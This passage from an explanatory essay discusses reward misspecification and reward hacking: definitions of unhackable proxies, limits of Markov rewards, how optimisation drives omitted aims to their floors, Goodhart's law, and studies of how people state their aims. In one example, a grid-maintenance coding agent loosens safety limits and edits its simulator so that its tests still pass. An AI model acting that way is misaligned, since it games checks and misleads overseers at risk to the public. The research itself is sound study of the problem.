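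A claim of unhackability can be much weaker than it sounds, depending on which policies it covers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a proxy corrected with human feedback is unhackable for a set of two policies, the proxy's best policy and a reference policy. If the best policy scores higher than the reference on the corrected proxy, it is not worse by the true reward. This is useful when deciding whether to replace one system with another, but it covers only a single comparison.

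### How much the strict result matters

Language models choose words with some probability, so Skalse and colleagues' result about random policies is more relevant to them. It suggests that almost any imperfect reward for a language model is hackable. Skalse and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about rewards learned from human feedback, and recommend using these rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before release.

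However, they say that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. A robot that learned to solve climate change and left the dishes dirty would score badly on a dishwashing reward and do a great deal of good. This policy would complete a reversed pair, but no robot will find it while learning to wash dishes. They worry more about simple, good behaviour that scores low. Such behaviour could appear early in training and lead developers to trust the reward, and further training would then replace the behaviour with something worse.

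*Correlated Proxies* (2024) tries to make the idea more practical. It calls the unhackability condition "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a definition of reward hacking should separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the aims, and should specify how far the true reward must fall before the result counts as hacking. Its definition starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward.

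*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) applies Skalse and colleagues' definition to training in which a verifier accepts or rejects each answer. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Before training, it accepts 50 answers in 100, of which 45 are correct. Afterwards, it accepts 80, of which 60 are correct. The share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10 to 25 per cent, but the model also gives more correct answers, so the policies before and after training are not a reversed pair. They would be if only 40 of the 80 were correct, because the number of correct answers would then have fallen. The share of wrong answers rises in both cases, so a developer who tracked only that share could not tell them apart.

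Another option is to ignore small reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* counts a reversal only if both gaps are larger than some tolerance ε, though it studies a related problem, errors in a system's predictions of what its actions will do. If rewards meet Sienicki and Sienicki's condition that S and H are never more than ε apart, they cannot have a reversal of that size. This is far easier to achieve than strict equivalence.

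### Whether one reward can express the aims

So far we have assumed that a careful enough author could write a reward function that matches H. Reinforcement learning has long relied on this assumption. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward signal.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, showed that this fails for the most common kind of reward, a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the current situation and action. One of their counterexamples has two situations and two actions, and the task is to take a different action in each. Imagine a robot that paints two doors, each red or blue, and an owner who wants the doors to be different colours. The reward for each door depends only on that door and its colour. Write R₁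 and B₁ for the rewards for painting the first door red or blue, and R₂ and B₂ for the second. The two good results earn R₁ + B₂ and B₁ + R₂, and the two bad ones earn R₁ + R₂ and B₁ + B₂. Both pairs add up to the same total:

(R₁ + B₂) + (B₁ + R₂) = (R₁ + R₂) + (B₁ + B₂).

The owner therefore can't pick numbers that make both good results score higher than the bad ones. If the good results tie for the top score, the bad ones get that score too.

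The failure occurs because the reward for the second door can't depend on the colour of the first. None of the four defects explains it, since the owner knows exactly what the task is and has left nothing out. The problem disappears if the robot's description of its situation includes the first door's colour.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) identifies exactly which sets of policies a Markovian reward can make optimal. Each situation must have a list of acceptable actions, and every policy that picks from those lists must be acceptable. A Markovian reward can't express "always go in the same direction" because going north in one place and east in another combines two acceptable actions into an unacceptable policy.

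Abel and colleagues found that such tasks are not rare. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small artificial environments and checked whether any reward could make exactly those policies the best. In nearly every type of environment they tried, some sets had no such reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. They also give an efficient procedure that either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but it needs an exact description of the environment. They prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even if no single reward works in all of them. A developer who doesn't know where a system will operate may therefore be unable to write one reward for it, even for a perfectly clear task.

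*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that if the goal is a single fixed policy, a reward of +1 for following it and −1 for departing from it is always enough. This easy case is little help in practice, because anyone who could write down the policy would not need to train a system to find it.

### The conditions for a reward to exist

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give the general answer. They start from people's preferences among histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and among lotteries that produce one history or another with given probabilities. A Markov reward that matches these preferences exists if and only if they satisfy five conditions:

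- Completeness: given any two lotteries, people prefer one or are indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, this stays true when both are mixed with C in the same proportion.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed number between 0 and 1.

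"Completeness" here describes the preferences, not the number of criteria on a list. It requires people to rank any two outcomes or regard them as equal, and people whose preferences are only partly formed may do neither.

The first four conditions are the classic ones of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and they guarantee a number u(h) for the value of every whole history h. An agent could then receive, at each step, the amount by which u has gone up, but working this out might require a memory of everything that has happened. The fifth condition removes the need for memory. It allows the value of a step t followed by a history h to take the form

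u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

where r is the reward for the step and γ is the fixed number, which discounts what comes later. The two doors break this condition. After a red first door the owner prefers blue for the second, and after a blue one the owner prefers red. Multiplying a preference by a number between 0 and 1 can weaken it but can't reverse it.

Firm limits violate a different condition, independence. Bowling and colleagues discuss a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Suppose its designer wants it to be as punctual as possible while keeping the chance of an accident on a trip at or below 1 per cent. A slow policy has a chance of 0.5 per cent and a fast one 1.5 per cent, so the designer prefers the slow one. Mixing each policy equally with staying parked, which carries no risk, reduces the chances to 0.25 and 0.75 per cent. Both are within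 the limit, so the designer now prefers the mixture with the fast policy. Independence forbids this reversal. A designer can approximate the limit with a large penalty for each accident, but a big enough gain in punctuality will always outweigh the penalty.

One could reply that such preferences are confused and that a rational designer would decide how much of one outcome to trade for another. Bowling and colleagues show what assumptions someone has to accept in order to use a reward, but they do not settle whether that reply is right. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses the drawbacks of accepting those assumptions. Anyone who writes a goal as a reward assumes that all the outcomes can be compared and measured on a common scale, and designers should at least know that they are assuming this.

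Rubrics avoid part of the difficulty because a verifier usually reads the whole response. A rubric for the painting robot could check whether the doors are different colours. But a rubric that scores one response at a time cannot require variety across responses. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* gives the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, which can't be the only optimal policy under a Markov reward. Similarly, suppose a developer wants a chatbot to vary the names of the characters in its stories. If ten names all earn full marks, a chatbot that always uses the same one will too. To reward variety, the developer would have to score a batch of stories together.

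## What optimisation does to aims that were left out

Developers often knowingly leave an aim out of their reward criteria because it is hard to measure. Whether this does harm depends on what happens to that aim as training raises the score. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) presents a small mathematical model of when raising the score makes outcomes worse.

### A feed with four aims

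The model represents the state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. More of any attribute is better, but each one uses resources, and the total used can't exceed a fixed limit. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The developers give the system a score that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of them. The system then changes the world step by step until the score is as high as possible. It can use any search method.

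Their main example is a service that recommends posts and videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D), and the value to them is simply the sum:

H = A + B + C + D.

Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, which the model represents as

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100.

Because the attributes are squared, each further point of an attribute uses more of the budget than the last. Going from 1 to 2 uses 3 units, and going from 7 to 8 uses 15. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers settle for the score S = A + B.

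Suppose the floors are all zero and the service starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), perhaps with a chronological feed that is good for diversity and well-being but earns little. This starting point uses the whole budget and is worth 16. The system could then lower C and D together to free up budget for raising A and B together.

| A and B, each | C and D, each | Score | Value to the designers |
|---|---|---|---|
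| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Score and value rise together until the feed reaches (5, 5, 5, 5), the best state the budget allows. A team that checked the feed before that point would correctly find that optimisation had improved it, even if they could measure all four attributes perfectly. Early gains therefore do not show that the criteria are complete.

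The value falls fastest over the last step in the table, by almost 1.9, while the score rises by only 0.14. A developer who watches only the score would think training was levelling off.

### Why the missing attributes end at their floors

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the score is at its minimum there. Suppose the system has settled on a state in which diversity, one of the attributes left out, is above its minimum. Lowering diversity slightly would leave the score unchanged but free part of the budget, which the system could use to raise revenue and so raise the score. Since a higher score was possible, the system would not have settled there. At (7, 7, 1, 1), for instance, cutting diversity from 1 to 0 frees one unit of the budget, enough to raise revenue from 7 to 7.07.

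The theorem does not imply that the final state is bad. If the service had started at (1, 1, 3, 3), worth 8, the same optimisation would have raised its value to 14.1. The loss in this example is also limited, since the final state is worth 14.1 wherever the service starts.

In other cases the loss has no limit. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026), a philosophical study of the model, gives an example with happiness x and beauty y. Value is x + y, the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the score counts only happiness. If beauty cannot fall below zero, optimisation ends near (4.25, 0), with a value of about 4.25. If the floor were −100, the system would give up another 100 points of beauty for about 0.07 points of happiness, ending near (4.32, −100) with a value of about −95.7.

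Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify exactly when this can happen. Their condition is that, for every level of value u, the states that are within the budget and worth at least u lie in a bounded region when the floors are ignored. Going far enough in any direction then either breaks the budget or brings the value below u. If the condition holds, then for any incomplete score and any u, a low enough floor under an unmentioned attribute guarantees that value ends no higher than u. If it does not hold, the guarantee fails for at least one incomplete score.

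The paper also gives a more intuitive condition that is enough to produce such regions. An attribute's *sensitivity* is the value gained per unit of budget spent on it. In the feed, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), which is 0.5 at level 1 and about 0.07 at level 7. Losses can grow without limit if every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, provided that value and cost are both sums of separate terms, one per attribute, and that marginal costs never shrink towards zero. Diminishing returns and rising costs are both common, and both push sensitivity towards zero.

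Neth objects that the bounded-region condition does not explain ordinary declines. The condition is not met whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, yet optimisation can still make things worse within that limit. Even when the condition is met, a high floor can prevent any decline. Neth proposes an easier condition to check, which requires that some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Optimisation must then end in a worse state than today's. Developers need only rank states to apply this condition, without putting numbers on their aims.

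The best feed with no diversity is worth about 17.3, so Neth's condition holds for any starting feed that has some diversity and is worth more than that. The starting feed worth 16 does not meet the condition, but optimisation still makes it worse by eliminating well-being along with diversity. A developer whose case does not meet the condition therefore cannot conclude that the omission is safe.

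### How much a safe objective would have to contain

One response is to include more of the aims in the score. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's aims a fixed score must contain before a highly capable system can safely maximise it. They consider scores that depend only on outcomes, not on the actions that lead to them.

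They define catastrophe using two baselines. One is a policy that contains no information about the world or people's aims, such as a network with random parameters. A humanoid robot with such a policy falls over and stays there, which is useless but does little harm. The other is a system that knows the world very well and maximises a random objective. It would rearrange the world to suit that objective, and very little that people value would survive. A catastrophe is an average result below a safety threshold chosen between these two levels, which only a competent system could produce.

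Their main theorem says that, to stay above the threshold, a score needs at least this much information about the aims:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × D.

Each outcome has some chance, averaged over the environments a capable system might face, that the system could bring it about if it tried. Here p is the highest of these chances. D measures, in bits, how far the safety threshold is above the result of maximising a random objective. The 1/p appears because the developers write the score before they know which outcomes will be possible. If each outcome has a one in a million chance of being possible, the score has to identify about a million safe outcomes for at least one of them to be likely to be possible.

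Suppose the value of outcomes runs from 0 to 1, the threshold is 0.5, and a random objective gets 0.01 (including an allowance for how much its results vary). D is then about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the score needs only about 2.3 million bits (290 kilobytes). Lowering the random objective's result hardly changes this, since each halving adds only about half a bit to D.

The requirement usually becomes impractical only when p is far smaller. Marklund and colleagues discuss a coding agent whose outcomes are complete histories of prompts, data and logs. The agent could bring about almost none of these exact histories on purpose, so 1/p is enormous. But this matters only because the theorem assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other. Under that assumption, learning that a blackout on Monday is bad would not help the agent judge a blackout on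 Tuesday.

They partly relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, so that outcomes in the same group have the same value but the values of different groups are unrelated. They argue that 1/p would stay large, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. That is plausible for narrow groups but less so for broad ones. A group such as "the power stays on and nobody is hurt" covers very many histories, and a capable system could nearly always achieve one of them. The theorem is therefore a strong result about aims with little pattern, unlike people's aims, which have a good deal. It also gives only a minimum number of bits, so a score that meets it can still be unsafe.

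Their electricity grid example does not depend on the size of the bound. A coding agent maintains the grid's software, and its score depends on having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces outages, and edits the simulator so that its code still passes. Developers could add a criterion against either trick once they had seen it, but they could not list every such trick in advance.

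Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Instead of simply maximising the score, the system chooses a mixture of policies P to maximise

λ × (average score of P) − (distance of P from P₀).

P₀ is a mixture of the harmless, uninformed policies, and λ is the optimisation pressure. When λ is close to zero, the system stays near P₀, and when λ is very large, only the score matters. The theorem is that, however few bits the developers can supply, some score and some value of λ make the system do better than P₀, provided that some of the uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. It supports limiting a system's optimisation, but it gives no method for finding the score or λ, so developers cannot use it to work out how much to limit the optimisation.

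### Scores that are almost right

These results leave open whether optimising a score is safe if the score is close enough to the aims. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, assume that training guarantees close agreement between what people value and what the system values, and let the system's power grow without limit. They call the system's values *catastrophic* if every way of optimising them harder and harder reduces human value to its minimum.

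In their example, an agent controls two railway switches that two trains are approaching. People give a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two settings in which one train turns, and 0 to both turning, which causes a crash. The agent's values are the same for the first three settings, but it gives the crash 1.0. One simple model of optimisation makes the probability of each setting proportional to

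(its starting probability) × e^(k × the agent's value for it),

where k is the agent's power. If the four settings start out equally likely, the crash has a probability of about 70 per cent at k = 10 and over 99 per cent at k = 50.

Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no state as perfect, there is a catastrophic proxy that disagrees with them about only one state. A system with 20 switches has over a million possible states, so a test would have to guarantee an error rate below one in a million to rule out such proxies. If people do regard some states as perfect, a proxy can have more errors without being catastrophic. For example, if they regard 300 of 1,000 states as perfect, and the other states are not all equally bad, a catastrophic proxy has to be wrong about at least 301. But a proxy with a single error might still rate a disaster as highly as the perfect states, and some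 ways of optimising it would lead to the disaster.

In a continuous world, such as one described by the positions of atoms, no error rate above zero is low enough to rule out a catastrophic proxy. Suppose a test guarantees that the system's values differ from people's by more than a small tolerance α in only a small fraction β of sampled states. For every α and β above zero, some catastrophic proxy still passes. The proof builds one by adding a very thin spike to people's own values at the worst state, so that the system ranks that state best. The spike can be thin enough that sampling almost never finds it, but an unlimited search for the highest point will.

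Cross and colleagues stress that this proxy is not natural, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. The theorem shows that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training tends to produce them. Estimating how likely they are would require knowing which proxies training favours. If it favours simpler ones, which is the obvious guess, the estimate can be made as high or as low as one likes by changing the language used to measure simplicity.

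In *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, an informal account of the same work, Cross notes that the worst cases are ruled out by a stricter test, which requires the two sets of values to be close in every state, not just most. This agrees with Sienicki and Sienicki's result that an error of at most ε everywhere leads to a loss of at most 2ε. Cross doubts that anyone could guarantee this, since a change in one small region can violate the requirement.

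Even a score that includes every attribute is unsafe if it weights them wrongly. Cross and colleagues call such scores *tradeoff proxies*. They prove that when the set of possible states is bounded, any state in which no attribute can rise without another falling can result from maximising some tradeoff proxy. In the feed example, maximising 100A + B + C + D leads to a state worth about 10.3. Maximising the incomplete score A + B led to a state worth 14.1, so omitting C and D did less damage than these bad weights.

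### When an omission does no harm

All of these results rely on assumptions, and an omission can be harmless when one of them fails. In the following cases, the developers lose little or nothing:

- The system cannot affect the missing aim, like the mug robot whose gripper cannot tip a mug.
- The missing aim has a floor that the developers can accept. A feed that by law must carry a certain amount of varied content cannot fall below it.
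- The attributes in the score are always the better use of resources. In one of Neth's examples, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, value is x + 2y and the score is y. With floors of zero, optimisation ends at (0, 5), worth 10, which is also the best possible state.
- The score itself depends on the missing aim, so that lowering the aim too far would lower the score.
- The search stops, or the developers change the score, before the losses outweigh the gains.

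The proof that unmentioned attributes end at their minimum values depends on resources being limited. The system gains from cutting diversity only because it can use the freed resources to increase revenue, so the proof also requires a score that can always rise with more resources. Many rubrics instead have a maximum score, so once a medical answer meets every criterion, adding a falsehood can't raise its score.

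Capping the reward removes the incentive to sacrifice omitted aims but does not protect them. Suppose the designers of the feed count A + B only up to 10. The system gets the full reward at both (5, 5, 5, 5), worth 20, and (5, 5, 0, 0), worth 10. Which one it reaches depends on where it starts and how it searches.

The proof also assumes that the system can lower one attribute without disturbing the others. As *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains, economists who study incentives for several tasks call two tasks substitutes if effort on one makes the other harder, and complements if it makes the other easier. An attribute left out of the criteria is safer if it complements one that is included. Suppose unhappy users leave the service, so revenue can never exceed twice the community's well-being. Maximising A + B then ends near (6.0, 7.5, 0, 3.0), worth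 16.4. Diversity still falls to zero, but well-being stays at 3 because that level is useful for revenue. The link does not protect well-being beyond that level.

The assumption of unlimited search is the least realistic one, since every real training run stops. Researchers often discuss what happens before that point under the name Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues tested how often it holds in small simulated environments such as grids and trees. They paired a randomly chosen true reward with proxies at various distances from it and gradually increased the optimisation pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. Their proxies were random mixtures of reward functions, so the figure does not estimate how often criteria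 written by developers would fail.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the effect of optimising a score also depends on how extreme its errors can be. The paper treats the score as the true goal plus an error. If very large errors are not especially rare, the options with the highest scores tend to be the ones with the largest errors, and further optimisation becomes useless or harmful.

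With milder errors, optimisation can keep helping indefinitely. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies the case in which goal and error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error. If the goal's variance is four times the error's and the two are unrelated, the goal averages about 0.8m among options that score above a high threshold m. Raising the threshold still improves the goal, although the score becomes less and less useful for telling which of these top options are better. In another of the paper's examples, large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal, and the goal falls to its minimum as the score rises. Developers usually cannot tell which case they are in, because in practice they cannot observe the goal or the error directly.

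### Limiting side effects, updating the score and stopping early

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use their model to test possible remedies. One is to stop the system from changing anything the score leaves out. If diversity and well-being stay fixed, every gain in A + B is a gain in total value. But this can also prevent any improvement. At (1, 1, 7, 7), diversity and well-being use 98 of the 100 units in the budget, and revenue and engagement are already as high as the remaining 2 allow. The feed's total value stays at 16, although the full budget could support 20.

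The remedy is also hard to apply, because developers cannot tell a system which things to leave alone if they have not listed them. Researchers have instead tried penalising large changes to the world in general. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult to do reliably.

Another remedy is for people to check the state of the world at regular intervals and either give the system a new score or switch it off. This alone does not guarantee an improvement, since a system could destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue between checks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is *efficient*, meaning that it lowers an unmentioned attribute only as far as it must to raise the score. Under this assumption, they prove that a score made up of the attributes with the highest sensitivities improves total value, as long as the world does not change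 too much between updates.

At (1, 1, 7, 7), revenue and engagement each have a sensitivity of 0.5, compared with 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers were right to start with A + B as the score. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are equal and the guarantee ends, so the designers should have stopped using the score there.

The two remedies work better together than either does alone. At each step, the score covers only the most sensitive and the least sensitive attributes, and the system keeps the others fixed. From (1, 1, 7, 7), it would first trade diversity for revenue until it reached (5, 1, 5, 7), worth 18. It would then trade well-being for engagement and reach (5, 5, 5, 5). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under their assumptions about value and cost, this procedure always leads to the best possible state.

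Neth points out that the designers left out diversity and well-being because they could not measure them well, yet the procedure requires them to measure both, along with how much each one matters at every step. If they could do that, they might not need a proxy at all.

Stopping early requires less knowledge. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline in their setting. In Neth's more informal version, people let the system optimise the best proxy they can think of, switch it off when things start to get worse, and look for a better proxy. They need to know only whether total value is rising or falling, and the system has to let them switch it off.

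It can be hard to judge even whether the system is raising or lowering total value. Some effects of optimisation appear late, and unrelated events such as natural disasters can lower total value while the system is helping. The designers of the feed cannot tell from the score when to stop, because A + B keeps rising to the end. Somebody has to notice near (5, 5, 5, 5) that further gains in revenue and engagement are no longer worth the losses in diversity and well-being, the two aims the designers could not measure well enough to include.

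## What people can and cannot say about their own aims

The designers of the feed knowingly left out diversity and well-being, but developers can also leave out aims without noticing. Suppose a company asks a doctor to write down what makes a good answer to a medical question. The doctor may forget to mention drug interactions. They may list accuracy and brevity but misjudge how much brevity they would give up for accuracy. Or they may have no settled view on whether an answer should give survival rates to a patient who did not ask, and form one only after reading an answer that does.

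A reminder may be enough to recover the forgotten aim, but it can't recover a view that the doctor has yet to form.

### Aims that do not come to mind

*Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) tested how many of their own aims people can list for an important decision. In the first study, 62 business students imagined that they had not yet chosen a business school and wrote down every aim relevant to the choice. They then read a master list of 28 possible aims, such as location and available electives, ticked those that mattered to them, and matched the aims they had written to the ticked ones. On average, a student had thought of 6.0 of the ticked aims unaided and recognised another 7.6 only after seeing the list.

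Many of the missing aims were important. When the students ranked their aims, 71 per cent had missed at least one of their own top five, and 10 per cent had missed the most important one.

The students ranked their aims straight after the matching, so they may have favoured the ones they remembered writing. In a second study, 70 students on a weekend course ranked theirs about a week later, and the results were worse. 35 per cent had missed their most important aim, and 79 per cent had missed at least one of their top five.

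Both groups had already chosen a school. The third study gave 28 students a week to think about a decision they had not yet made, the choice of a summer internship. The researchers sent a reminder and encouraged the students to consult other people. The students still produced only 6.8 of their aims on average and recognised another 7.9. On a nine-point scale of importance, they rated the aims they had produced 7.4 on average and the ones they had missed 6.8.

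Keeney found a similar pattern at Seagate Software, a company that the disc-drive maker Seagate was putting together from about a dozen firms it had bought. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, asked about customers, shareholders and other groups they might have overlooked, and sent each of them a written list to correct. The combined list had 39 specific aims. The average executive had named 14 of them, and only one had named more than half. The executives agreed as a group that the combined list expressed what the company wanted, so an executive who never mentioned employee benefits may have forgotten them, or may just have been happy to accept a colleague's aim.

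### Does the list create the aims?

When people choose their aims from a printed list, they may tick some that they don't care about. Few people who read "personal growth potential" will say that it doesn't matter to them, and someone who wants to seem thorough may tick almost anything. Bond and colleagues reply that the students were anonymous and were unlikely to rate an aim as very important if they had ticked it only for show. In the internship study, the students also rated an aim that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees, at an average of only 2.9 out of 9. This suggests that they rated aims carefully, but it is weaker evidence that they ticked carefully, because the mentoring aim was never on the list.

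The objection casts more doubt on the averages than on the rankings. A student might tick a few extra aims to be agreeable, but would have little reason to rank one of them first a week later. But the rankings cannot rule out that reading the list gave some students a new aim.

Better evidence comes from people who had to find their missing aims without a list. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) asked 295 business students for their aims in choosing an internship. The students listed 6.4 aims on average, and each then received one of six requests to add more. Five of the requests began with a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant aims on the first attempt.

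| Request | Aims added, on average |
|---|---|
| Review the list and add any that are missing (no warning) | 0.55 |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 |
| Warning, then add any more, under four category headings | 3.56 |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 |

Only one in five of the students given the plain request added anything. Most people apparently think their first list is complete and stop looking unless someone tells them it isn't.

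The students rated the added aims about as highly as the original ones, at 7.2 and 7.3 out of 9. These ratings need some caution because the students had also been warned that the aims people miss are just as important to them as the ones they list.

In another experiment, some students saw four sample aims for choosing a business school, three of them about reputation or ranking, before listing their own. They did not list significantly more aims of their own than students who saw no examples, and they later recognised more aims that they had missed, an average of 10.8 against 7.9. Bond and colleagues suspect that the examples led the students to focus on similar aims.

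People's attention also narrows when they aren't shown examples. The researchers sorted the aims from the first business-school study into four categories. Students listed an average of 2.6 aims in the category they covered best and 0.6 in the one they covered worst. If the students had missed aims evenly across the categories, the averages would have been about 1.8 and 1.4. Similarly, a doctor writing a rubric might give five criteria about drugs and none about how the patient will feel on reading the answer.

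Prompting doesn't help people recall all their aims. Twenty doctoral students listed their aims for a dissertation topic, then tried again with category headings as prompts. They found about three more relevant aims, but when they saw a master list, they recognised about nine more that they had missed both times.

### How much each aim matters

Someone who has listed every aim still has to say how much each one matters. Psychologists test whether people can do this by comparing the weights people state with the weights their choices imply. If a person picks one home from each of 100 pairs, and the homes differ in size, kitchen quality and traffic, researchers can use a statistical model to find the weights that best reproduce those choices.

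Early results were discouraging. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed studies of this kind in 1971 and concluded that people overestimate the weight they give to minor factors and underestimate how much they rely on a few major ones. For example, a doctor might report weighing seven symptoms when two explain nearly all of his or her diagnoses.

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) argue that research from the 1970s and 1980s probably misjudged how much people know about how they make choices. It assumed that everyone multiplies each attribute by a weight and adds up the results, but many people take shortcuts. They may choose by a single attribute, give the same weight to every attribute they consider, or note only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. Fitting a model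 of the full calculation to these people's choices can produce the wrong weights, which makes their accurate reports look mistaken.

Morris and colleagues asked participants to make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, with nine attributes for each option, and then to report the weight they had given each attribute. They inferred each person's actual weights by fitting several models to the choices. Only 40 per cent of participants had used the full calculation. The average correlation between stated and inferred weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern. About half of the participants in the home studies had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them.

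These results surprised specialists. The researchers described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody went higher. Observers who saw all of the participants' choices and earned money for accurate guesses did worse than the participants, with correlations 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. People therefore seem to know something about their weights that they could not have worked out just by watching themselves choose.

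The older pessimism therefore looks too strong, at least for simple choices. But these participants saw the nine attributes in a table and were told to notice how they were choosing. A doctor who reads a page of medical advice has to pick out the attributes first. Participants also knew their weights better than the shortcuts they had used. Only 35 to 47 per cent reported their shortcuts correctly, though guessing would have given about 17 per cent.

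People who know their own aims well may still report them too imprecisely to define a reward. In the home studies, stated weights were off by an average of about 0.12 or 0.13 on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose a doctor's choices imply weights of 0.5 for accuracy and 0.4 for brevity, but the doctor reports 0.4 and 0.5. If answer A scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for brevity, and answer B scores 0.5 and 0.9, a reward using the reported weights would rank B above A, although the doctor's choices imply the opposite ranking.

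| Weights | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by the doctor's choices | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Stated by the doctor | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Each weight is off by only 0.1, yet a reward built from the stated weights would favour the answer that the doctor likes less.

People also apply their weights inconsistently over time. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The two sets of ratings agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59 (1 would mean identical ratings). One person's rating would have had to change by about 4.4 points on the ten-point scale to clearly exceed ordinary noise.

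Despite the paper's title, this is better evidence of noise than of drift. The average rating rose by 0.44 points, which could easily be chance, and the weights the researchers gave to originality, clarity and six other qualities did not change significantly. Their statements about how important each quality was to them also helped to predict their overall ratings. This is only mild evidence that they knew what they valued, since many sensible ways of weighting the same eight scores would probably predict the overall ratings fairly well.

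### Preferences that people have yet to form

People can report how much weight they give an aim only if they have a definite weight for it. The psychologist Amos Tversky pointed to a large body of evidence that people give systematically different answers to questions that ought to be equivalent. In a well-known example, which Lichtenstein and Slovic demonstrated in 1971, many people choose a bet with a likely small prize over one with an unlikely large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet. One explanation is that people who are asked for a price focus more on the size of the prize, because both are amounts of money.

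Many psychologists conclude that people often construct a preference when asked for it, partly from whatever the question brings to mind, rather than recalling a stored one. This would help explain why the form of a question affects the answer as much as it does. A developer who asks raters which of two answers is better may therefore end up with a different reward model from one who asks the same raters to score each answer out of ten, even if neither measures the raters' preferences badly.

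Sometimes people cannot decide how much of one aim they would give up for another, even after long thought. The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and yet they are not equally good. For example, someone may be unable to say whether a career in law or in music would be better for them. If the two were exactly equal, an extra £100 a year in the law job would make law the better choice, but for most people it would not. Chang thinks such options are still comparable, in a way that "better", "worse" and "equal" do not cover, though other philosophers call them incomparable.

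On either view, the person's preferences violate Bowling and colleagues' completeness condition, so no reward can match them. A chatbot's developers could have such preferences about frankness and comfort in replies to bereaved people. If a form requires a weight for each, the developers will supply two numbers, and training will use them as if they were exact.

### Criteria that change during grading

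People also form preferences while they judge an AI system's work. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which nine professionals wrote automatic checks for a language model that had to pick out well-known names from tweets. The study found that people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading the outputs helps them work out their criteria, which the paper calls *criteria drift*.

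Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had a rule that the extracted names must be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output that broke it even once. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns. Another participant, who had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained only the hashtag #Nike, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

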